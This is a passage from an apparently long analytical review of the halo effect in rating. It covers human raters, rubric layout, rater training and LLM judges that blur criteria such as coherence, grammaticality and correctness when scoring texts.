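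The design has other weaknesses. Of the 549 workers who rated reviews, 137 took part in both conditions, as did 262 of the 589 who rated profiles. The separation was also incomplete, because 169 review raters and 178 profile raters scored more than one criterion in the separate condition. The variance across criteria can only come from these workers. If they remembered their earlier verdicts, the experiment understates the effect of joint scoring.

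The conditions also ran in a fixed order, so practice or boredom could explain part of the difference. The paper contradicts itself about that order, with one passage putting the joint tasks last, to keep workers from seeing all the criteria early, and another putting them first. Workers were also paid 2 cents for a separate task with one score and 5 cents for a joint task with five, which gave them a reason to hurry through the joint one. The result is still fairly convincing, because it appeared in both sets of texts and fits what psychologists had found with ratings of people.

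### Correcting for a shared impression

Joint scoring is cheaper, so Ito and Kashima tried to remove its bias afterwards with a statistical model. Their base model treats each score as a sum:

score = t + q + b + c + noise.

Here t is the general quality of the text, q is how much better or worse the text is on this criterion, b is the worker's leniency, and c adjusts for criteria that tend to get higher or lower scores. The amount of noise can differ by text, worker and criterion. The computer finds the values that best fit all the scores, given mild starting assumptions about each.

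The base model does not account for a worker's impression of a particular text. If a worker likes a review and gives it a 5 on five criteria, the model treats the scores as five separate pieces of evidence that the review is good.

The first change replaces t + b with a worker's overall impression of a text, which affects all five criteria. This impression varies around t + b with a variance of 1, like the general impression in the simple model of halo, where the variance was g. Five ratings of 5 can now come from one unusually good impression, so they change the estimate of quality less.

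Under the starting assumptions, and ignoring other terms, one worker's five scores carry about 29% of the weight they had in the base model. The assumptions put the noise variance of a score at about 2, so the average of five scores has a noise variance of 2/5, or 0.4, in the base model. The impression adds 1, which brings the total to 1.4, and 0.4/1.4 is about 29%. Agreement between workers therefore counts for more.

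The second change assumes that a worker's noise on a given text is equally large for every criterion. It is meant to capture the similarity of scores within a joint task.

To test the models, Ito and Kashima drew 5 to 10 workers who had scored every text on all the criteria together, and estimated text quality from their scores. They used Spearman's correlation to compare these estimates with the averages of the 100 separate ratings, and repeated the test 20 times for each group size. The figures below are averages over the six group sizes, and the columns for single criteria also average over the five criteria.

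| Model | Reviews, general quality | Reviews, single criteria | Profiles, general quality | Profiles, single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| With impression | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| With equal noise | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| With both | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The impression improved accuracy considerably for reviews but made almost no difference to single criteria for profiles, where the model with both changes did worse than the base model. Anyone who needs only the general quality of a text has little reason to collect five scores.

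The gains are also less certain than they look. More workers should give better estimates, but the base model's correlation for the general quality of reviews was 0.34 with five workers, 0.64 with seven and 0.31 with ten. Ito and Kashima did not report how accurate a plain average of the joint scores would have been, so modelling the impression may partly compensate for a weak base model. The standard of accuracy, an average of 100 separate ratings, also has problems. Averaging cancels the impressions peculiar to individual workers, but keeps any impression that most of them share. Only 19 workers for reviews and 23 for profiles had scored every text jointly. These seem to be the same people who had scored everything separately, in which case their own ratings make up about a fifth of the averages used to check them.

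### The grid layout of rubrics

Most rubrics are grids in which every criterion has the same number of levels. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that this layout can produce scores that look like a halo effect. They studied a Western Australian writing test in which about 200 markers scored stories by about 87,000 schoolchildren a year. The rubric had nine criteria, seven of them scored from 0 to 7.

The children's total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for getting all 1s, all 2s or all 3s on the nine criteria. About 55% of children had the same score on at least seven criteria. Their reading and mathematics results had no such clusters, so it was unlikely that the children themselves fell into three groups.

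Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that markers gave similar scores across criteria because of their general impression of each piece. They had 27 markers score 632 pieces of writing, with each marker scoring only one criterion, so nine people contributed to every child's total. The scores were still similar across criteria, which rules out markers copying from one score to the next. Humphry and Heldsinger also conclude that a general impression was not the main cause, but it could still have been, since nine markers who each find a story mediocre may all give it a 2.

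Next, they looked for shared content in the definitions. Level 2 for form required a beginning and a complication, while level 2 for text organisation required two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the first requirement almost has to meet the second. They reworded the levels to remove this overlap and tried the new version with 20 markers and 300 pieces of writing. The apparent halo fell only modestly.

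The remaining explanation was the rubric's layout. A team compared about 100 children's texts and defined only as many levels for each criterion as they could tell apart, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The new rubric had ten criteria and a maximum score of 42 instead of 60. Scores had clustered for five years, but over the next three they formed a smooth distribution with a single peak.

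A change in the children is unlikely to explain such a sudden and lasting difference. But besides changing the number of levels, the redesign dropped criteria such as subject matter, added others such as characterisation and setting, and based its descriptions on children's actual writing. The study therefore shows that the new rubric as a whole removed the clusters, but not that the layout alone did.

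The clusters could also disappear while halo remained. Suppose a marker scores entirely by impression. On the old grid, a weak story gets a row of 1s and a slightly better one a row of 2s, so the total jumps by nine. On the new rubric, the slightly better story may gain a point for vocabulary and none for paragraphing. The totals spread out even though the marker has not judged the criteria separately. Humphry and Heldsinger accept that the shape of the distribution is only a symptom. They say the markers' comments and scoring patterns also pointed to finer distinctions. Comparing the correlations between criteria under the two rubrics would be a more direct test, but the article does not include them.

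They did check the new rubric against another method. Twenty judges compared pairs of texts and picked the better one, and the resulting scale correlated at 0.92 with the rubric scores. This is reassuring about the total score, but it doesn't show that the new rubric is an improvement, because they didn't run the same check on the old one. It also doesn't show whether the separate scores are distinct.

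### The order of the criteria

The position of criteria on the page may matter too. Saal and colleagues describe a 1949 study in which the correlation between two traits seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the rating form, an effect its authors called "proximity error". Kim reviews more recent eye-tracking research in which raters looked longest at a rubric's leftmost criterion and least at its rightmost.

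Kim tested the effect of criterion order directly by having eleven newly trained Korean raters score 30 English essays about smoking in restaurants on a 7-point scale. They scored content, organization, vocabulary and language use in that order, in reverse and in random order. Every rater used all three orders, at least a week apart, and groups of raters used them in different sequences. Only one criterion appeared on the screen at a time, and raters could not go back to change a score.

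Kim concludes that random order reduced halo slightly. The main evidence is a separation index, which compares the differences in difficulty between criteria with the error in measuring them. It was 4.68 for the standard order, 4.36 for the reverse order and 6.44 for the random order. A higher value means that raters distinguished more clearly between criteria that are easy to score well on and those that are hard. But the index can miss halo, because scores on two criteria can rise and fall together perfectly even when the criteria differ in difficulty.

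The effect is much smaller in the correlations. The six correlations between criteria average 0.73 for the standard order, 0.78 for the reverse order and 0.73 for the random order. The variance of a rater's scores for the same essay suggests an effect in the opposite direction, since it was highest in the standard order (0.66, against 0.56 and 0.59). With 11 raters and no test of the differences between orders, the safest reading is that order had at most a small effect. Differences between individual raters were more consistent, with the same two raters showing signs of halo in all three versions.

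Kim suggests that similar criteria influence each other when they appear one after the other. Content and organization are next to each other in the standard and reverse orders, as are vocabulary and language use. But the experiment was a weak test, because a random order of four criteria still puts any given pair next to each other half the time. An order that always kept similar criteria apart would be a better test. Ito and Kashima shuffled the criteria in their joint tasks, but this did not remove the effect, and workers still gave more similar scores than when they rated one criterion at a time.

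The difference was larger between the new raters and four experienced teachers, who scored the same essays one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. The average correlation between the teachers' scores on different criteria was 0.39. As with the experts and crowd workers in SummEval, the gap must come from the graders. It could be due to the teachers' experience, the separate sessions or random error in their scores, and the study's design doesn't separate these explanations. The teachers' highest correlations were still between content and organization (0.61) and between vocabulary and language use (0.51), which suggests that these pairs really overlap.

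Scoring criteria together does not always produce high correlations between them. In *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect*, Sheppard (2019) examined 122 rubrics she had completed for students who led class discussions. The highest correlation among the five criteria was 0.34, and several were close to zero. Random error could be hiding some halo effect, but her scores did not all reflect a single overall judgment.

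### Annotators of LLM responses

Of the three features, joint scoring has the strongest evidence that it makes people's scores on different criteria more alike. Layout probably matters too, though the Western Australian study does not isolate its effect, and the evidence on order is weak. None of these experiments used LLM responses, but the MRBench annotators also scored the criteria jointly and on a grid, so their labels likely contain some halo effect.

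It is harder to say how much annotators mix criteria. Even a careful reader has difficulty telling coherence, organization and readability apart, so a general impression can influence all three ratings. Whether a tutor has stated the final answer is a matter of fact, and an annotator who dislikes a reply can still rate that correctly. Actionability and guidance are probably somewhere in between. The effect in MRBench could therefore be small for some pairs of criteria and large for others, and a single estimate from restaurant reviews would be a poor guide to either.

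A better experiment would randomly assign annotators to score either one criterion or all of them on the same LLM responses, during the same period and for comparable pay. In the single-criterion condition, a different person would score each criterion, so that no one's judgment on one could influence their score on another. The difference in covariance between the conditions would estimate how much halo joint scoring adds. This estimate would exclude any halo from the overall impression that annotators form even when they score only one criterion. Scoring each criterion separately for all of MRBench would require annotators to read a reply and its dialogue 12,768 times instead of 1,596, so a random sample of replies would be more practical.

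## Does telling annotators to treat criteria as independent work?

Maurya and colleagues acknowledged that MRBench's criteria depend on one another, but they gave all four annotators a brief instruction to treat each as "independent" and "orthogonal", in order "to minimize confounding factors and potential biases". They don't name the biases, but the halo effect is the obvious candidate, because the same annotator assigned all eight labels to a reply.

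An annotator could read the instruction as a request to judge each criterion independently. But "orthogonal" also means uncorrelated, as annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science would know. They could conclude that their labels on different criteria shouldn't be correlated, even when replies that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others.

The study can't show what effect the instruction had, because every annotator received it. Desired labels still clustered in the same replies far more than chance would predict, but perfectly accurate labels would also cluster somewhat. In the pilot, the annotators looked for redundant criteria and named none, but this is weak evidence that none were redundant, because their instructions described the criteria as independent. Maurya and colleagues offer the MRBench labels as a starting point for studying how the criteria influence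 one another.

### Less halo, no change or over-correction

The instruction may have worked as intended. An annotator who has just marked down "24 × 10 = ?" for guidance would remember the instruction, judge actionability separately and answer "yes". Labels on the two criteria would then correlate only as much as the replies warrant.

It may also have changed nothing. People can't easily correct an influence they don't notice, as with the students who rated the Belgian instructor. Thorndike's similar instruction to his officers did not prevent high correlations, though he had no uninstructed group either. (Scores from one LLM judge correlated above 0.93 despite a prompt that forbade mixing criteria, but that says little about people.)

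The third possibility is that annotators over-correct. A tutor's reply that overlooks the student's mistake usually deserves a "no" for identification, location, guidance and actionability. An annotator who is anxious to keep the criteria separate may find four identical labels suspicious and change one to "to some extent", which makes that label wrong and hides a real overlap between the criteria.

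A lower correlation would not show whether the instruction had removed the halo effect or led some annotators to push their labels too far apart. Suppose guidance and actionability have a true correlation of 0.5, and uninstructed annotators produce 0.7. If instructed annotators average 0.5, the halo effect may be gone. But half of them may have ignored the instruction and stayed at 0.7, while the other half overcorrected and reached 0.3. Researchers need the correct labels to tell the difference.

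### Why agreement does not detect halo

Maurya and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.71 between annotators, but this isn't evidence that the instruction worked, as the invented labels below show. All four annotators judge guidance correctly. A and B base their actionability labels on guidance, though B makes one exception. C and D judge actionability separately, and each makes one mistake.

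| Reply | Guidance | True actionability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

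On actionability, A and B agree on seven of the eight replies (kappa 0.75), while C and D agree on six (kappa 0.53). But C and D each label seven replies correctly, while B labels five correctly and A four, the number expected from random guessing. The true correlation between guidance and actionability is zero, but the correlation is 1 in A's labels, 0.77 in B's, 0.26 in C's and −0.26 in D's.

The pair with halo agrees more because both annotators follow the same rule, whereas C and D make their mistakes on different replies. Halo lowers kappa only when the annotators form different impressions of the same reply. Shared over-correction would also go undetected, because two annotators who both avoid giving a reply four identical labels, and both change the same label, will agree perfectly.

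### Training raters to avoid halo

Psychologists have tested stronger versions of the instruction on people who rate job performance. In error training, a trainer explains rating errors such as halo and how to avoid them. Raters in these experiments judged people, usually on videotape, rather than LLM output, but some of the experiments included an untrained group and a standard for the correct ratings, both of which MRBench lacks.

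*Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975) randomly assigned 60 managers to a workshop, a group discussion or no training. In the workshop, managers rated videotaped job candidates and got feedback on their errors. The discussion groups discussed examples of each error and worked out solutions.

The test for halo came six months later. Half of each group read a folder of very favourable information about a candidate and half read a very unfavourable one. Neither folder mentioned education. Everyone then watched the same interview about the candidate's education and rated it on a 9-point scale. Untrained managers gave an average of 8.4 after the favourable folder and 6.8 after the unfavourable one, a difference that accounted for 27% of the variance in their ratings. The gap was 0.4 points in the workshop group and 0.2 in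 the discussion group.

This is good evidence that training can reduce halo itself, because the interview was the same and only irrelevant information differed. With only ten managers per folder, though, a modest halo effect could have gone undetected. Managers in the discussion group had also learned not to rely on first impressions, and they seem to have over-corrected. They rated a candidate at 7.0 when her good answers came last but 4.7 when they came first. Untrained managers gave her almost the same rating in either order.

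Both forms of training were far more elaborate than a sentence in the guidelines. Latham and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a lecture or a warning failed to change ratings, though the errors there were overrating people in senior jobs and comparing candidates with one another. The closest parallel to the MRBench instruction is a short lecture that Borman gave in 1975, advising 90 managers not to cluster their ratings across criteria. Halo fell afterwards, but the ratings' accuracy showed no clear trend. A later study in which students heard a lecture did not reproduce the fall in halo.

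### Less halo without better ratings

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) tested error training against an alternative later called frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared definition of each criterion and examples of the behaviour that earns each score. Raters then practise and learn how close their scores were to the correct ones.

Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to error training, frame-of-reference training, both or neither, with 27 in each group. The students then watched six videotaped managers, each talking with a problem employee, and rated the managers on five criteria with 7-point scales. Every training programme lasted about 90 minutes and used the same two practice tapes. In error training, the trainer introduced one practice manager as very good, although his true scores ranged from 3.31 to 6.08. The trainer then told students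 who had rated him highly on everything that they had committed halo error and should look for both strengths and weaknesses.

The true scores were the average ratings of 14 experts who had studied the scripts. The experts agreed closely. Agreement alone would not rule out a halo effect they all shared, but their ratings also generally matched the scores the scripts were written to portray.

| | No training | Error training | Frame-of-reference training | Both |
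|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess correlation between criteria | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the excess across students | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average distance from the true score, in points | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Correlation with the true scores | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The excess is how much higher the correlations between a student's ratings were than those between the true scores. It is measured on Fisher's z scale, which stretches correlations near 1. An excess of 0.50 would raise a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.78, while an excess of 0.05 would raise it to 0.54. Pulakos's method section gives the opposite sign, but her results and her other measure of halo support this reading. The last row converts her averages from Fisher's z back to correlations.

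Error training almost eliminated the excess correlation and accounted for 27% of the variation in it between students, but it did not bring ratings significantly closer to the true scores. Frame-of-reference training did, accounting for 30% of the variation in distance from the true scores, even though most of the excess correlation remained. Judging the two programmes by their effect on halo would have favoured the one with less accurate ratings.

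Individual students' correlations could also be wrong even when the average excess was near zero. The excess varied more among students with error training than among untrained students. If it followed a bell curve, about 45% of students with error training had correlations below the true ones, compared with about 2% of untrained students. Some of this variation is noise, since each student rated only six managers, but over-correction probably contributed. Several students in the combined programme told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid errors, though they would have preferred more uniform ones.

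Error training did improve one measure of accuracy, the correlation with the true scores, which reflects how well students ranked the managers on each criterion. But adding it to frame-of-reference training lowered that correlation from 0.84 to 0.77. That could be because students were watching their own ratings instead of the managers, or because two programmes had to fit into the time for one.

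Other experiments also found inconsistent effects on accuracy. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) used tapes of actors in two jobs, and training reduced halo without making ratings more accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, reports that in Bernardin and Pence's 1980 experiment, students with error training rated less accurately than untrained students, but gives no effect size. Stamoulis repeats their explanation that error training teaches a new scoring habit, with lower averages and lower correlations, whether or not it suits the people being rated.

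Stamoulis tested a prediction based on this idea, that error training would harm people who already rated well and do little for those with unusual standards. The accuracy results did not support the prediction. So it is reasonable to say that warnings against halo can make ratings worse, but it is unclear who is at risk and how often this happens.

### Shared definitions and examples

The evidence for frame-of-reference training is more consistent. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and concluded that the training is effective at improving accuracy. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe it as the preferred method of training assessors, which psychologists proposed because error training had produced inconsistent results.

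Some of the advantage of frame-of-reference training may come from practice rather than definitions. Stamoulis notes that in several experiments only the frame-of-reference group practised and received feedback, and that its training sometimes lasted twice as long. Pulakos avoided both problems and still found a clear benefit. Gorman and colleagues also caution that experts may disagree about the "true" scores and that researchers define them in different ways.

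Maurya and colleagues gave MRBench's annotators definitions, worked examples and a quiz with feedback, which is similar to frame-of-reference training. If the annotators' labels are accurate, this training is a more likely reason than the instruction to treat criteria as independent. But the labels could be fairly accurate and still overstate the correlations between criteria, as the ratings of Pulakos's students did after the same kind of training. Overstated correlations would matter more to a researcher studying how guidance relates to actionability than to a developer who wants to know which tutor gives better guidance.

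The comparison is limited because Pulakos's students watched each conversation once and scored it afterwards from memory, whereas MRBench's annotators can reread a reply and have only three labels to choose from. Halo and any effect of the instruction may therefore be weaker in MRBench. A direct test would give only some annotators the instruction and have all of them label pairs of replies, each made up of an original and a version edited to differ on one criterion. If the label for guidance changed when an edit affected only the tone, that would be halo. The instruction would have worked if annotators who received it changed that label less often and were no less accurate on the unedited replies.

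### When each failure gets only one label

Some evaluations go beyond instructing annotators and sort failures into mutually exclusive categories, even though the failures overlap. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) examined the results of this approach on 2,316 answers from twelve LLMs to maths word problems in eleven languages.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer for evidence of several categories of failure. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a required part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct but a later one introduces an error that carries through to the end. An answer that mentions a discount but never subtracts it can fit both definitions. Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of those the categories were collapse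 and drift.

A program then gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When collapse was tested first, it was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty swapped the tests for collapse and drift, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across all six orders that could affect the result, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, even though the answers and the judge's evidence stayed the same.

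Beesetty recommends reporting how often categories occur together, and counting every failure that shows evidence of a category instead of only those labeled with it. MRBench's labels already allow this. Researchers can see which labels occur together, whatever the independence instruction did to individual labels, but they couldn't if each failure received only one label.

The 50.1% is an imperfect measure of true overlap, because the judge checked for all the failures in one call and marked collapse too often. On 142 wrong answers, it marked collapse in 66.2%, while native speakers of the eleven languages marked it in 36.6%. A second round of native speakers agreed well with the first (kappa 0.659 on the 121 answers where both gave a clear verdict), but neither round agreed much with the judge (kappa at most 0.094).

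Beesetty then gave the same model the instructions written for the native speakers. For the 106 answers on which the model also gave a clear verdict, its kappa with the second round rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The new instructions had a narrower definition, an example and one yes-or-no question instead of a search for every failure. Any of these could have caused the increase, but none was an instruction to treat the categories as independent.

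The agreement between the native speakers has the same weakness as the agreement between annotators A and B. Participants in both rounds read the same example, and Beesetty notes that they may have agreed because the example led them to the same narrow interpretation of collapse. Repeating the exercise with a different example, or with none, would test this explanation.

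## Do LLM judges tell criteria apart?

LLM judges are easier to test for halo than people are. A researcher can make one quality of a text worse and have the judge score both versions in separate calls, so the first version can't affect the second score. If adding spelling mistakes lowers the score for factual accuracy, true overlap doesn't explain the drop, because the facts are the same in both versions.

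### Damaging one quality at a time

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024; NLG stands for natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained to grade. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval's four criteria correlated more strongly with one another than the experts' scores did. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts overall, but it seemed to confuse the criteria even more.

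The researchers started with 1,000 well-written summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and made 18 edited versions of each, mostly with GPT-4. Each edit was meant to damage one quality, such as grammar, along with any broader criterion that includes it, such as fluency. The judges scored the texts from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, with one criterion per prompt. Forty annotators also compared edited and unedited versions of four texts. When the criteria had detailed definitions, the annotators' most common verdicts matched the intended effects in 94.4% of cases.

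These are the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores after four of the edits:

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Added details that the source can't confirm | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

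GPT-3.5 failed most clearly on texts with conflicting facts. In one example, a friend recommends brands other than Apple in the original summary and Apple in the edited one. Both versions are grammatical, but edits of this kind lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, out of a possible 4. Spelling mistakes lowered scores for grammaticality much more than for coherence. GPT-3.5 could therefore separate some criteria, but a factual contradiction lowered its scores on all of them.

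Reordering the sentences revealed another weakness. The annotators agreed that this damaged coherence, but GPT-3.5 hardly lowered its score. If a judge misses the faults specific to a criterion, its score for that criterion may depend largely on other features of the text.

Because each prompt contained only one criterion, the judge couldn't have copied its scores from one criterion to another. Hu and colleagues also told the judge to rely solely on the given criterion, but the improvements were slight and unstable. The scores still converged when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judge applied a default standard of quality regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

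GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage but worse at ignoring damage irrelevant to the criterion. Prometheus did worst on both tests. A more capable judge may detect more faults and still count them against the wrong criteria.

### Improving one quality at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, looked for a similar problem in harder tasks. They use the term "criteria entanglement" for a judge's tendency to give similar scores across criteria even when a response is plainly weaker on some of them. For role-play dialogues, they had an LLM improve only the storyline, by removing repetition and contradictions. The LLM had to keep more than 90% of the wording and leave the characters' behaviour unchanged. They also tested edited pieces of creative writing.

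An edit counted as a success if it raised the judge's score by at least 10 points for role-play or 0.5 points for creative writing. Li and colleagues also report a baseline for unedited texts, some of which presumably crossed the threshold because the judge's scores vary from run to run. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Judge | Role-play, unedited | Role-play, edited | Writing, unedited | Writing, edited |
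|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 9 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 17 | 15 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B | 15 | 28 | 19 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 21 | 8 | 34 |

On average, the rate rose from 12% to 18% for role-play and from 11% to 28% for creative writing. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, had the highest rates for edited texts in both tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in role-play to its rubric, which has the judge deduct points for specific flaws and handle each criterion independently. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks, scales and thresholds also differ.

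The measure is a poor test of entanglement because the edit improves the text. A dialogue with less repetition and fewer contradictions deserves a higher storyline score and a higher total. A rise in the score for the characters would be evidence of entanglement, because their behaviour had not changed. The success rates don't distinguish that rise from a deserved one, so they can't show how often judges mix criteria.

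### Five criteria in one call

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a judge scores several criteria together despite an instruction not to mix them. It uses Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. The four main judges are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

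In a single call, the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion it gave a short justification and one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion mattered for that question and gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues converted all six verdicts into scores from 1 to 5.

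The prompt instructed the judge not to mix criteria, and gave the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness. But its definitions included hints that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge that followed these hints would give correlated scores on the two criteria even if it obeyed the instruction.

Feuer and colleagues then tested how well the five scores accounted for the overall verdict. They fitted a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others:

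overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error.

R² is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the fitted formula reproduces. A second formula added the square of each score and the product of each pair, so that, for instance, style could matter more when an answer was correct. The unexplained share is the share of the variation that the better of the two formulas does not reproduce.

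| Judge | Explained by weighted sum | Explained with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

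Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained share as a sign that judges depart from their own rubric. Part of it may instead come from judges following the prompt, which called for them to change the weights to suit the question. For example, safety might decide the verdict on a question about medicines, and style might decide the verdict on a poem. The regression fits a single set of weights to all the questions, so these changes appear as unexplained variation. DeepSeek-R1-32B also failed to give a readable score in 13% to 17% of cases in the two settings without reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers recorded these failures as ties.

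Even so, a judge is a poor tool for diagnosing what went wrong if its criterion scores explain only about a tenth of its overall verdicts. A developer who raised a model's scores on the five criteria could not count on a better overall verdict.

The regression does not measure halo, because it would explain 100% of the overall verdicts both for a judge that picks the answer it prefers and copies that verdict to all five criteria, and for a judge that scores each criterion independently and adds the scores with fixed weights. If anything, DeepSeek-R1-32B's low R² is evidence against a single impression controlling both the criterion scores and the overall verdict, which would make them agree.

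### Are the correlations above 0.93 a sign of halo?

Correlations between criteria are more direct evidence on whether judges mix them. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations were above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges cannot meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

That conclusion depends on whether the correlations are response-level or system-level, and Feuer and colleagues do not state which. They are probably system-level, because the study is about how judges rank models. Its reliability measure treats each question as a test item, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also notes, which makes the models the test takers. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, so even a perfect grader would have found that some were better at almost everything.

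Averaging over 500 questions can turn a tiny response-level correlation between criteria into a high system-level one. Suppose that each model has a general ability that affects all its scores equally, with a variance of 0.1 across models. The rest of each score has a variance of 1 and is unrelated from one criterion to another. The correlation across single responses is then 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. Averaging over 500 questions reduces the variance of the unrelated part to 1/500, or 0.002, so the correlation between the models' averages is 0.1/0.102, or 0.98.

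Feuer and colleagues found a similar effect in their other results, where the five criteria explained 70.3% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's single verdicts but 99.8% of the variation in the final model ratings. They argue that converting verdicts to ratings hides the judge's inconsistency, though averaging would have removed much of it anyway.

In MRBench, human labels for some criteria also correlated very highly across systems, though they differed on many individual replies. If Feuer and colleagues' correlations were in fact calculated across individual responses, they would be much stronger evidence of halo, because single answers rarely succeed or fail so uniformly across criteria.

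Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and the researchers conclude that joint scoring did not cause the problems they had found. The check did not include completeness or safety, and it compared model rankings rather than the correlations between criteria. Models that differ so much in ability would probably keep similar rankings even if the halo effect changed a lot. Still, the result suggests that joint scoring was not the main reason the criteria ranked the models similarly. Real differences between the models could explain that similarity, as could a halo effect that also occurs when criteria are scored separately.

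### Halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring provides better evidence about single responses. Each of its 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian essays three times, marking all five of the exam's official competencies in one call. The raw correlations between these marks include true overlap, so Sunkavalli tried to remove the effect of the essays' general quality before measuring halo.

The method uses a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. Suppose the model predicts 130 and 110 for an essay on two competencies, and a judge gives 160 on both. The residuals are 30 and 50, both positive. A judge's residuals on two competencies correlate if they tend to be positive for the same essays and negative for the same essays. Sunkavalli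 averaged this correlation over all pairs of competencies to get a halo score for each judge.

| Judge | Halo | Correlation with human totals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
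| Nova Lite | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Nova Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The mean halo score was 0.264. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human marks to a similar degree but had very different halo scores, so choosing a judge by its agreement with humans is not a reliable way to avoid halo. Newer versions were not consistently better. The halo score fell from 0.38 for Llama 3.3 to 0.16 for Llama 4, but rose from 0.25 for Nova Lite to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite.

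A residual correlation can still reflect real overlap between competencies as well as halo. The model gives each essay a single level of quality, so any other content two competencies share stays in the residuals. The method can also miss halo. If every judge raises all five marks because of the same elegant opening, the model treats the increase as higher quality and removes it from the residuals.

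### The comparison with human raters

The Brazilian data contain only one set of human marks per essay, so Sunkavalli used two sets of English school essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize for the planned comparison between the judges and trained human raters. Two trained raters had marked several traits of every essay in these sets. The human halo scores were between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, or 0.148 overall. The LLM judges' mean of 0.264 was 0.116 higher, just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance.

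This comparison set LLM judges' scores on Portuguese essays against human scores on English ones, so Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the traits of the English essays. When Sunkavalli fitted a single statistical model to the judges and human raters together for each set, the result reversed.

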